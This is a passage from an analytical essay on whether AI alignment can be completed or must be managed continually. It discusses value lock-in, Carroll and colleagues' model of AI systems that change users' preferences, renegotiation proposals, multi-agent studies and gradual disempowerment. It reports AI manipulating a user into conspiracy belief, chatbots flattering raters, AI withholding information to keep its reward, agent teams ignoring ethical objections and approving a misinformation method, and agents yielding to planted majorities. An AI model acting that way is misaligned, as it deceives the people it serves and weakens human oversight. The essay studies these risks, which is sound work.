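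The specification is just as difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" and "causation" are hard to formalise in general, and suggest using several specifications at once. There may also be a limit to how much a specification can include. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* treats alignment as reaching approximate agreement on many objectives. It proves that once there are enough objectives or parties, no amount of computing power can avoid a large overhead. It recommends agreeing on a shorter list or setting priorities, so somebody would have to decide what to leave out of the proof.

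A guarantee might also have to be renewed. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and a world model written beforehand could be wrong about them. Their guarantees can also be limits on the probability of harm, with society choosing the acceptable level. If Guaranteed Safe AI succeeded, it would make risk management far more rigorous, but people would probably still have to accept some residual risk and update the models.

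Recent work has moved toward narrower uses. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led. In an interview with ARIA (2025), the programme's director described abandoning the selection for one part of the programme and widening another. The widened part had focused on controlling physical systems and would now produce general mathematical tools for checking software, hardware and groups of AI agents. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* divides the work into these tools and their applications. The first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, according to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

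These are sensible places to start, since it is much easier to specify what a chip should calculate than what a good adviser should say. Verified software could also limit what a misaligned agent can break into, without anybody proving anything about the agent. But this falls far short of a guarantee for a general-purpose AI system.

### An endless problem and several finite ones

One reason for doubt comes from the essay *alignment is infinite*, which argues that if humanity keeps getting better at thinking, it will have to keep working out how to do so safely, and most of that work will always be unfinished. The essay explicitly denies that this claim is about *provably* getting a good future.

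The essayist calls this the "big alignment problem" and distinguishes it from several small ones, which are finite. One is to create a system smarter than humanity that is fine to create. The essayist's first solution is humanity a year from now, after another year of learning mathematics and science. This shows that something can be smarter than we are now without being a separate mind, although it sounds like cheating. Another small problem is to end the present period of high risk from AI, which humanity could do by understanding the danger and banning artificial general intelligence.

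The big problem of alignment can't be solved once and for all because there are endless possible ways of thinking, and people can rarely prepare for a new one before it arrives. A bright person in 1900 could hardly have foreseen the internet and worked out how to manage it. People had used Euclid's method of deriving mathematics from axioms for about two thousand years before Kurt Gödel and others discovered some of the most important facts about it. People usually have to try a new way of thinking, at least in a laboratory, before they understand it, and by then it is already close to wider use.

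The essayist argues that a single finite method for handling whatever comes up, a "Grand Method", is as implausible as a fixed protocol for all future mathematics, because both would have to keep producing new ideas. Finding a method of finding methods would be no easier.

This answer is persuasive, although fixed procedures can sometimes cope with things that nobody foresaw. The rules for amending the American constitution date from the 1780s, and people have since used them to give women the vote and to ban alcohol and later allow it again. But people still had to work out at the time whether alcohol should be legal, which supports the essayist's answer.

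The argument depends on humanity continuing to become more capable. The essayist grants that a being whose only goal was to turn planets into diamond could finish its work and stop thinking, but expects that almost any values, including ours, would require further growth.

None of this conflicts with Carlsmith's definition of solving alignment. His milestone is one of the small problems, and the big problem resembles the "safety at all scales" that he deliberately leaves out. He and the essayist could agree that people might reach his milestone but would never finish working on the big problem.

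The essayist recommends that humanity make itself smarter, very carefully, instead of building smarter AI and managing the risk. On this view, people should not make a separate mind more intelligent than humans any time soon, perhaps ever. The essayist presents this as a background view to defend in later notes. It does need a separate defence, because becoming smarter ourselves is also endless, so endlessness can't be the reason to accept one path and reject the other.

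The essayist concedes most of this in a footnote. Someone could agree that alignment never ends and still want AI systems to do the work for us. The essayist expects such a future to contain "basically nothing meaningfully human", but admits that the argument so far doesn't establish it.

Großmann also thinks the work never ends, but he would monitor AI and restrict particular uses, while the essayist would ban artificial general intelligence. The choice between them depends on whether people could still manage anything after building something smarter than themselves.

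## Do changing human values make alignment impossible to complete?

A proof that an AI system meets its specification is of little use once people stop wanting what the specification describes. Großmann argues against a single alignment target because people disagree about values, their values change over time, and AI influences them. These three problems don't make alignment equally hard to complete.

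Disagreement about values wouldn't make alignment endless if it never changed, because people could settle it once, by a vote or a compromise, although some would dislike the result. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that combining everyone's interests always requires a collective judgement about which values to pursue, so any system will be misaligned with somebody. Many researchers haven't made that judgement. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a survey of alignment research in language processing, found that "underspecified" was the most common label for what papers were trying to align a system with.

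Human values change over time, so developers have to keep updating their systems. It is harder to deal with the influence AI can have on those values, because developers learn what people want by asking or watching them, and the AI may already have changed what they want.

### An assistant from 1958

In Gallup's first poll on marriages between black and white people, in 1958, 4% of Americans approved. In 2021, 94% did. Suppose a developer in 1958 had built an AI assistant that matched majority opinion exactly, and that every newspaper, law firm and household used it.

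In the same year, Richard and Mildred Loving married in Washington, D.C., and went home to Virginia, where the police arrested them for it. Mildred Loving wrote to the attorney general, Robert Kennedy, in 1963, and was referred to civil liberties lawyers. In 1967 the Supreme Court struck down the bans on interracial marriage that Virginia and 15 other states still had. The assistant would presumably have declined to help with her letter, and it would have told young people who asked for advice that such marriages were wrong.

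The assistant would therefore have preserved the old opinion and obstructed the arguments and court cases that changed it. This danger, that powerful AI could keep a society's values as they were at one time, is called *value lock-in*. Regular updates might not have prevented it. A developer who surveyed the public again in 1968 might have found little to update, because the assistant had spent ten years advising people against such marriages. A rule of following every change of opinion would be no better, since opinion can also get worse.

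### A model of preferences that an AI can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies the problem for one person and one AI system. In its opening example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. The assistant cannot follow both instructions.

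The usual model of a system that acts step by step is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a *reward function* that scores every step. The system looks for the way of acting with the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues add the person's *cognitive state*, written θ, which covers anything that affects how the person scores the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change the person's cognitive state.

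Their main example concerns Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Suppose the system recommends videos. Each day it either shows Bob conspiracy videos or leaves his feed alone. A day of the videos makes him a conspiracy theorist, and a day without them changes him back. These are the scores he would give:

| | Feed left alone | Conspiracy videos |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
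| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Recommender systems typically score each day by the person's reaction that day, for example by counting clicks. If the app never shows Bob the videos, it scores 10*n* over *n* days. If it always shows them, it loses 100 on the first day, while Bob still hates them, and gains 100 on every later day, for a total of 100*n* − 200. Never showing them scores higher over two days (20 to 0), but always showing them scores higher over three days (100 to 30) and over a month (2,800 to 300). An app that plans at least three days ahead will therefore turn Bob into someone he would have hated to become.

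Nothing in the model determines whose scores are honest. If Bob minds more than −100 suggests, he could change his score to −10,000, but the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores too.

Making the app plan only one day ahead would protect Bob, but it would also lead the app to choose clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes people trust the recommendations less tomorrow. A system that plans further ahead may avoid clickbait, which was one reason YouTube explored longer planning. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon removes every incentive for unwanted influence.

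### Eight notions of alignment

If the person doing the scoring can change, someone has to decide which version of that person to go by. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide, including two of their own (constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD).

| Notion of alignment | Whose scores count | What the app does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's on each day | Converts him | It pays to make people easier to please. |
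| Final reward | Bob's at the end, for the whole period | Converts him, even in one day | His earlier objections count for nothing. |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | It can lock in whatever he first wanted. |
| Natural shifts reward | Those Bob would have had without the app | Leaves him alone | It gives up on helping him develop better than he would have alone. |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's on each day, but the app must not alter how he would have developed | Leaves him alone | Often only inaction qualifies. |
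| Myopic reward | Bob's today, ignoring the future | Leaves him alone | It still favours clickbait, and the system is less capable. |
| Privileged reward | Those of one Bob whom somebody picks | Depends on the pick | Somebody has to pick. |
| ParetoUD | Those of every Bob there could be | Leaves him alone | Often only inaction qualifies. |

ParetoUD requires that every possible version of the person finds the system at least as good as no system. Among the policies that meet this requirement, it selects one that cannot be made better for one version without becoming worse for another.

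Several rules that protect Bob fail for Derek. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, and he will hate it if he becomes one. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there while he is miserable. The natural shifts and myopic rules have the same result.

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave Bob and Derek alone, but they also prevent help that many people would want. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercise, but once she has exercised, she is glad she did and wants more nudges. Under either rule, the trainer must do nothing.

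Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, so any rule based only on the scores and how actions change them must treat the two cases alike. Yet most people would want the app to leave Bob alone, and many would want the trainer to nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right answer may depend on facts outside the model.

This is their most important result, but it doesn't prove that no good rule exists. A richer model could include whether the system deceived the person, or whether the person agreed beforehand to being changed. Diana might have signed up for the trainer because she knows she won't feel like exercising once she is on the couch, while Bob never agreed to be drawn into conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express preferences about being changed. But prior consent wouldn't settle every case. Alice agreed in advance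 to have her requests refused, and it is still unclear whether the assistant should refuse to order her dinner.

The examples are also tiny, and the researchers chose their scores. They show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. Real systems provide some evidence. Developers often train chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers, which resembles final reward because people judge an answer after it has affected them. A chatbot can then get better ratings by flattering or misleading the judge, and chatbots do flatter people. That fits the theory, though it doesn't show that anybody's values have changed.

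### When an AI system moves its own target

Großmann calls it *performative target shift* when an AI system's actions change the preferences and values that people later use to judge the system. He adapts the term from "performative prediction", where a forecast affects what it forecasts, as when a published warning that a bank will fail leads customers to withdraw their money. In his example, people who deal with AI systems all the time may gradually become more willing to let them act on their own.

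Bob's app does this to one person. Carroll and colleagues think their model could be extended to the combined preferences of a society, where the shift would be harder to detect. Suppose 30% of people approve of AI systems granting loans without human review, and five years later 60% do. We couldn't tell from the survey alone whether the systems had become fairer, people had grown used to them, or people had asked their assistants about the subject and received reassuring answers.

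Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing a person's preferences with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. To apply this definition to the loans, researchers would need a similar group of people who had not used AI, which will become harder to find as AI spreads. Großmann doesn't estimate how large these shifts are, so he establishes a risk but doesn't show that AI's effect outweighs the ordinary causes of changing opinion.

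The risk that an AI system will change people's values is as much a problem for managing alignment as for solving it. A developer could retrain the system on new preferences every month, but people it had already changed might ask to stay that way. Anyone who relies on regular feedback to keep a system aligned also needs to check how the system is affecting that feedback.

### Contracts that can't foresee everything

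Lawyers and economists have long dealt with agreements about a future that nobody can foresee. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI system's reward function to an employment contract. A *complete* contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every situation, and almost nobody can write one. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, since the parties probably don't expect delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten. People can't think of every case, and covering the ones they do think of takes time and money. Sometimes they leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate then or let a judge decide.

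Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she would feel guilty if she broke it and knows she could lose money, her job or her reputation. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

To address this, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to learn to predict which actions a community would judge wrongful in the circumstances, and to give those actions negative weight in their decisions. They consider programming a community's norms into the robot as hopeless as writing a complete contract. If the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment, for example, nobody would care about the vase, unless it was sacred to the patients.

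This would deal with much ordinary change, because the system's predictions could follow the norms without anybody rewriting its reward function. But somebody still has to fill the gaps when the norms are unclear. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that in a substantial portion of the data used to train models on human preferences, the stated principles conflict or don't favour either answer. The annotators who compare the answers must then use their own judgement. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) likens them to judges, but argues that they have too much discretion and that too few people scrutinise how they use it. Judges usually have to give reasons, and a higher court can overrule them.

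The community can also be wrong. In Virginia in 1958, a system that correctly predicted which marriages the community would punish would have steered the Lovings away from theirs. The law changed because they had broken it. Renegotiation is also difficult because an AI system that expects people to rewrite its reward function might withhold information to keep the original one.

### Can a fixed rule follow changing values?

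A developer could avoid updating a system every time people's values change by building it to follow the current instructions of its *principal*, the person or organisation it answers to. The rule stays the same when the instructions change, just as "the current prime minister" still refers to the right person after an election.

This rule is enough for many tasks. An assistant doesn't need a theory of how values change to help a user with a spreadsheet. The rule would even have helped Mildred Loving. If she, and not the state of Virginia, had been the assistant's principal, it would have written her letter regardless of what most Americans thought.

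Carroll and colleagues prove that, formally, a fixed rule is always available. Once somebody has chosen a notion of alignment, they can restate any problem with changing preferences as one with a single reward function, by treating the whole history of the interaction as part of the current state. But the proof doesn't help anyone choose that notion. The most obvious fixed rule is to satisfy the person's preferences at each moment, and following that rule led to Bob's conversion.

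A defender could reply that carrying out a request is different from maximising someone's satisfaction over a month. An assistant that handles each request as it comes, without planning for later approval, has no incentive to change Bob to make him easier to please. This is a good reason to build such assistants, but doing so means giving up some of what people want from long-term planning, and it doesn't settle which of Alice's instructions the assistant should follow.

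Another reply is to align AI with what people would want on reflection, if they knew more and thought more clearly. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists such "ideal preferences" separately from instructions, intentions, interests, values and the preferences people reveal by their choices. If reflection would lead everyone to one definite answer, the target would stay fixed and only people's knowledge of it would improve. Many Americans in 1958 might have approved of the Lovings' marriage if they had understood genetics better and known more black families.

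It is hard to find out what people really want, and Carroll and colleagues see two ways to do it. Developers could infer it from people's biased and inconsistent answers, but this requires an accurate model of the biases, and other researchers have shown that it is impossible in general to learn both the biases and the preferences from behaviour. Developers could also try to put people into a state in which they judge without bias, which for some philosophers would mean making them omniscient. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that each person has a single true set of preferences to discover.

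Sharpe's objection to letting an AI work out morality also applies here. If an AI in 1958 had predicted that Americans would approve of interracial marriage if they reflected on it, most Americans would have taken the prediction as proof that the AI was faulty. Reflection may give alignment a fixed target, but people would still have to keep checking their estimates of that target.

### Does a fair process solve the problem?

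Gabriel (2025) thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, rather than identify the true ones. In his talk *A Matter of Principle?*, which shares its title with a paper he wrote with Geoff Keeling, he argues that AI should be aligned with whatever principles a fair process produces. In his view, aligning AI with a user's intentions, or training it to be helpful, honest and harmless, doesn't take seriously the need to justify a system to the other people it affects.

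*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies, with 2,508 participants, that tested one candidate for a fair process. Some participants chose a principle for an AI system from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position they would have. They chose principles that prioritised the worst-off more often than participants who knew their position, and were more likely to endorse such principles on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than politics or attitudes to risk. This is encouraging evidence that a process can reduce self-interest, but the studies don't establish that people would make the same choices a generation later.

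Großmann agrees that a fair process is more plausible than a single correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. It does, but this may be worthwhile. A majority vote in 1958 would have kept the ban on interracial marriages like the Lovings'. Someone behind a veil of ignorance, who might turn out to be Mildred Loving, would have had good reason to lift it. Ideas about fair procedure change too. In 1958, for example, many Southern officials prevented black citizens from voting. But people who disagree about a decision can often agree on how to make it, so a process may need revision less often than a list of values.

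*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* puts less weight on public participation in training AI and more on holding AI accountable. Its model is the unelected official, such as a public health officer, whose decisions people can accept because elected bodies oversee the office and the official can give reasons that people can challenge. This allows for changing values, since people can challenge a decision for reasons nobody had thought of when the rules were written, but it requires somebody to keep hearing the challenges.

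### Would a finished updating mechanism count as a solution?

*Alignment as a Dynamic Process* considers AI systems whose own aims change fundamentally during their lifetimes. It argues that aligning these systems means designing a "meta-function" that guides their changing aims towards a stable state in which they behave in line with human values. A developer might hope for a similar function that also followed changes in human values and never needed changing itself.

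Such a mechanism should count as a solution, because the solution view doesn't require the system's behaviour to stay the same. A thermostat keeps responding to the weather after its designers have finished their work. But it can't change which temperature people find comfortable. If it could, it might save fuel by making them like the cold, and its designers would have to decide whether to allow that.

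A finished mechanism for AI would need a rule for such cases. Developers could write parts of one, such as a ban on deception and a requirement that people can always change their minds. These might cover most cases, but somebody would have to judge whether each remaining influence was more like Diana's trainer or Bob's app, and new cases would keep arising as AI systems found new ways to influence people. Engineers might finish the mechanism while other people kept making these judgements indefinitely, which is why some researchers propose continual negotiation between people and AI systems.

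Changing human values don't make every kind of alignment impossible to complete. Carlsmith's milestone is largely unaffected, because people can avoid losing control of AI and gain access to its benefits without settling on a final list of what they value. Changing values are a much bigger obstacle to complete alignment with human values, mainly because AI can influence those values.

Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people don't need a theory of which wishes should count to help a friend whose wishes change. But a friend's influence is limited, and people can get a second opinion. If hundreds of millions of people take advice from the same few AI systems, they will find it much harder to get a second opinion that those systems haven't influenced.

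## What would it mean to renegotiate alignment continually?

When a contract between a trade union and an employer expires, their representatives meet, exchange offers and sign a new one, and the workers' pay changes the following month. Anyone who wants people to renegotiate alignment continually must likewise specify who negotiates, through what channel, how often, and what changes afterwards. Union members can also refuse to work, which matters a great deal here.

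Most proposals of this sort rest on a *co-evolutionary* account of alignment, which holds that humans and AI systems keep changing each other and that alignment is therefore a relation both have to maintain.

### Alignment as an ongoing process

In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that they often gave a shallow definition of value alignment or none at all. They propose defining it as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents" that puts abstract values into practice and balances the conflicting demands of different groups. Großmann considers this definition close to his own view.

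The process begins with *identification and operationalisation*. People express what they value and settle their conflicts, and developers turn the result into something a system can act on. The next step is *calibration*, in which people watch what the system does, report problems and get it adjusted. If they find that they overlooked a value or a group of people, they identify the values again.

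How often alignment needs renegotiating depends on what has changed. A care robot may have to behave differently with a patient than with the patient's family, so it must adjust in the time it takes to move between rooms. Someone who used social media for entertainment may decide after a year to protect her mental health, and the recommendations should then change. Whole societies change more slowly. People still value honour, for example, but have banned the duels men once fought to defend it. For changes this large, McKinlay and colleagues advise keeping the whole system replaceable, which means not letting other processes depend on it too heavily.

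They leave open how often to reassess a system, and they worry about users' privacy and the effort involved. Someone who uses 20 AI systems and gives each one ten minutes of feedback a month would spend 40 hours a year on it. There is also little evidence yet about how well the process works, because most evaluations in the review were simulations or theoretical proofs, and few involved people using a system.

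### Who adapts to whom?

*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Hua Shen, 2024) reviews more than 400 papers and objects that much of the field treats alignment as a one-way process, in which AI adapts to humans. Its framework adds "aligning humans to AI", in which individuals and society also adjust how they think and behave. Some of these adjustments are uncontroversial. For example, people who ask a chatbot medical questions should learn that it can invent references. But a bank customer who stops appealing when an AI system refuses her a loan has adjusted too. A two-way account therefore needs a way to decide which side should change.

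Joel Leibo and his colleagues doubt that everyone has to converge on the same norms. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) compares society to a patchwork quilt, in which communities keep different norms about what is appropriate. They answer the charge of relativism by arguing that a quilt's strength depends on its stitching, whatever its pattern. By stitching they mean the methods people use to learn norms, adapt them and resolve conflicts, which researchers can study rigorously. This approach works well when communities can leave each other alone, but is less helpful when they must make a single decision together, such as whether a company may release a dangerous model.

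*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) is about AI agents that negotiate with each other on behalf of different people. Each agent has to cooperate with other agents, serve its own user and respect human values in general, and doing one of these well can undermine another. For example, two pricing agents that cooperate smoothly might keep prices high at their customers' expense. Carichon and colleagues call alignment a "dynamic and social process" and want researchers to build simulations that measure all three requirements together. Their position paper has no experiments and draws most of its predictions from studies of human groups, which AI agents may not resemble.

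*Alignment as Institutional Design* places the bargaining inside a single hypothetical AI system, whose five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, compete for computing resources. If the system invents a plausible answer, the knowledge module detects a conflict with its stored facts, and the modules responsible lose resources in later rounds. Honesty becomes the strategy that uses the fewest resources, much as property rights make trade more attractive than theft. Humans decide which modules exist, set how strongly they restrain each other, and watch for trouble, such as the rules module losing nearly all its resources. The paper reports no test of whether this would make a system honest, and it concedes that the modules might settle on bland answers that take few resources to produce. It also leaves the human side of the negotiation entirely to the designers.

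Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, wants to give that role to the people an AI system affects. Tang draws on the ethics of care, which holds that those who receive care should judge whether it has helped. Tang also favours many AI systems, each serving a particular community, over one system for everybody.

Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the AI company Softmax, goes further and treats AI systems as members of the group. In what he calls "organic alignment," members serve the group because they are part of it, much as cells serve a body without each receiving orders. Softmax studies this by training groups of agents together in simulated worlds. The comparison is uncomfortable because a body routinely kills cells it no longer needs, and humans would want assurance that they would not be treated the same way.

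| Proposal | Who negotiates | Channel | How often | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinlay and colleagues | Users, developers and AI agents | Feedback and reassessment | Left open | The agent's behaviour, its values or the whole system |
| *Societal and technological progress* | Communities with different norms | Their methods of resolving conflict | When conflicts arise | Local norms |
| Carichon and colleagues | AI agents acting for different people | Communication between agents | During shared tasks | The agents' joint plan |
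| *Alignment as Institutional Design* | Modules inside an AI, under rules set by designers | Competition for computing resources | Modules constantly, designers occasionally | What each kind of behaviour costs |
| Tang | The people affected | Public deliberation | When a community raises a problem | Laws and the standards an AI must meet |
| Shear | Humans and AIs as members of one group | Repeated interaction | Constantly | What each member learns to care about |

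The proposals differ most in how directly ordinary people can object. In Tang's proposal, they speak for themselves. In the proposal by Carichon and colleagues, they depend on an AI agent to speak for them, and in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, they depend on a designer they have probably never met.

### From a complaint to changed behaviour

Carichon and colleagues give the example of AI agents that must arrange deliveries of medical aid after an earthquake. The agents act for a humanitarian organisation that wants to help those in greatest need, two governments that each put their own citizens first, and a delivery company that wants to keep costs down. The process McKinlay and colleagues describe could handle a complaint about these deliveries. The details that follow are invented.

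Suppose the agents agree to deliver as many treatment kits per hour as possible, and each truck carries 100 kits. A round trip takes one hour to a city on the coast and six hours to a hospital in the mountains, so a truck delivers 100 kits an hour on the coastal route but only about 17 on the mountain route. As long as the city needs more kits, the hospital gets none. On the third day, a doctor at the hospital complains to the humanitarian organisation.

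1. The organisation's staff check whether the agents broke their rule. They followed it perfectly, so the fault is in the rule, which left out something people care about.
2. The parties return to the question of what they value. The organisation asks for one truck in six to go to the mountains. The city's government objects, and the company wants payment for the longer trip. They settle on one truck in ten, and the organisation pays the extra cost.
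3. Engineers add the new rule and run it on the previous day's requests, to check that the hospital would have received kits.
4. A truck arrives the next morning. The doctor reports that half the kits need a refrigerator, which she doesn't have, so the agents change the next load.
5. The parties agree to review the rule in a week, when the mountain road should be clear.

The doctor's complaint changed what the agents did, but she had no agent of her own and none of the four parties had to listen to her. She succeeded because the organisation took up her case and could have withdrawn its supplies. Without that threat, the other parties could have kept the old rule.

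In a real case from Taiwan in 2024, fraudsters were running online advertisements that used deepfakes, AI-made imitations of famous people, to sell fake investments. The digital ministry, which Tang then led, texted 200,000 random phone numbers and brought together 447 people to discuss the problem online in small groups. The participants wanted platforms to verify who was advertising and to share liability for victims' losses. Within months, parliament passed a law with such requirements. Parliament could compel the platforms, so the citizens didn't have to win them over. This is good evidence that deliberation can lead to quick action, but it was a single round on one narrow issue, and it changed companies' duties without changing how any AI model behaves.

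### Do aligned agents make an aligned group?

If AI agents are going to negotiate for people, it matters whether agents that behave well individually also behave well as a group. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Anthropic, tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, mainly using Anthropic's Claude models. They gave the same task to a single agent and to an "AI organization" of agents with different roles, and compared the results.

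In ten of the 12 tasks, agents worked as consultants, emailing each other and giving business advice in situations where American regulators had accused a real company of breaking the law. One of these tasks was to advise a regional bank on how to increase its profits, a problem that the lender Countrywide had addressed through discriminatory lending, which led to a $335 million settlement. In the other two tasks, teams of agents wrote software, in one case to recommend news articles and in the other to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Both involved a conflict between a business goal and an ethical one, since false articles drew more views and treatment cost money.

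With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. An AI grader scored the consultants' proposals from 1 to 7 against Claude's constitution, which sets out Anthropic's published principles for the model. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average. Part of the gap arose because they refused the task more often, and refusals earned a perfect ethics score. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them also preferred the single agents' ethics, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

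The agents' messages suggest two reasons. Managers split the work into narrow pieces, so an agent preparing a financial forecast didn't consider whom the plan might hurt. When other agents did raise ethical concerns, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them. The objectors could refuse to take part, but they couldn't stop the project. Reviewers didn't help much either. One software agent wrote a method that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent approved it, although it had written a more balanced method itself.

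A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, nearly closed the ethics gap between single agents and organisations on the consulting and sepsis tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the consultants' gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05. On the news task, single agents and organisations improved by the same amount, so the gap stayed at 0.14. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone. Better training of individual agents can therefore make groups behave better, but developers can't assume that it will and need to test the groups too.

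De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied peer pressure among language models in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on topics from immigration policy to cats and dogs. In a typical run, 50 copies of one model each held one of the two opinions. The program repeatedly picked a copy at random, showed it the others' opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support.

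Let *m* be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B, so that *m* runs from −1 to 1. The chance that an agent chooses A closely fits

*P* = ½ {tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1},

where *β* measures how strongly the model follows the majority, *h* measures its own bias towards A, and tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A about 60% of the time. If 95% of the group supports B, it chooses A only about 4% of the time. That is less than the 5% who support A already, so the group stays with B although every member leans towards A. With a stronger bias of 0.4, the agent would choose A about 12% of the time, and support for A would grow until the group switched. For this value of *β*, a group can get stuck if the bias is below about 0.27.

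For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where groups can get stuck. For a small version of GPT-5, about 30% did. Outsiders can exploit this. When the researchers added 35 agents that always supported one side of a question about gender to a group of 50, the group switched to that side and stayed there after those agents were gone. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

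This experiment is weaker evidence about alignment than its title suggests. De Marzo and colleagues count an agent as aligned when it follows its own default opinion, even on harmless questions such as whether it prefers cats. The agents also saw only a list of opinions, with no arguments, and the researchers turned the models' reasoning off or down to a minimum. The finding matters more for negotiation, because agents that give in to a majority this easily would be poor representatives for anyone in a minority.

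Großmann uses both studies to argue that alignment does not carry over from individual agents to groups, so people must establish it again at each level. But he cautions that neither study shows that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. A perfectly aligned consultant might have insisted that somebody read its warning. The earthquake example suggests that the problem could remain even with perfectly aligned agents. The mountain hospital was nobody's client, so it could still go without kits if each of the four agents served its own client faultlessly.

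### Can people keep the power to refuse?

The strongest objection to continual renegotiation is that it needs parties who can say no, and people may lose this ability as AI improves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It describes a gradual loss of control that could happen without any AI system seizing power or disobeying its owner.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they can't function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A nurses' strike today forces a hospital to close its wards, but it would be only a nuisance if AI systems and robots did 90% of the nursing. Governments could also become less responsive to their citizens, as often happens in states that live on oil revenue and don't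 depend on taxes.

Each loss of influence could also cause others. Companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to lobby for weaker rules on AI. AI systems that produce most news and entertainment could make people's loss of influence seem normal, and voters might then ask for less of it. A company or government that kept humans in charge would risk falling behind one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues think people could end up permanently unable to influence the institutions they live under.

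On this account, people might keep filling in feedback forms and attending assemblies long after the negotiations had stopped mattering. Carichon and colleagues see a similar danger in people's growing reliance on agents whose behaviour slowly shifts, because both the misalignment and the loss of autonomy would be hard to notice.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied on LessWrong that he doubts this would happen if developers could cheaply align each AI system with the intentions of the people it serves. People could then ask their own AI systems what was going wrong and how to protect their interests. This is a good reply to the worry that nobody would notice, but it is less convincing about what people could do next. A worker's AI might correctly tell her that she will lose influence if every company automates, but she can't prevent that alone, and each company may still gain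 by automating. Her AI may also be much weaker than her employer's.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people and institutions will continue to determine AI's effects. If they are right, people should have time to notice that they are losing influence and respond. Großmann agrees that institutions shape AI's effects, but replies that they also change in response to AI. For example, a court that receives ten times as many filings may start using AI to read them, which would give the people who filed them less access to a human judge.

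People can also have power without being economically necessary. Most retired people can't strike, yet in many countries they have secure pensions because they vote and the law protects them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these protections have existed only in societies that needed most of their adults to work. Nobody knows whether the protections would survive without that need, and this uncertainty is a reason to strengthen legal rights while people still have economic power to back them up. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people have and finding ways to strengthen it.

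People can keep renegotiating alignment only if their ability to reject a system, switch it off or replace it is not itself open to renegotiation, even when giving it up would be convenient. *Alignment as Institutional Design* makes a similar exception when it calls human oversight "a permanent structural requirement", though oversight by designers alone would not protect everyone else. Protecting the ability to refuse also costs money. The humanitarian organisation in the earthquake example might have to keep some of its own trucks and drivers, although AI agents could run the deliveries more cheaply. In most years the drivers would have little to do, but the organisation could turn down a bad agreement and still reach the hospital.

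## How do aviation and nuclear power manage risk, and does AI resemble them?

People who want to manage AI alignment as a continuing risk often point to aviation and nuclear power, which have run dangerous machines for about seventy years and are still working to make them safe. Both industries depend on *redundancy*, which means having spare capacity in case something fails. Airliners, for example, have more engines than they need to stay in the air.

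### One failure in a billion hours

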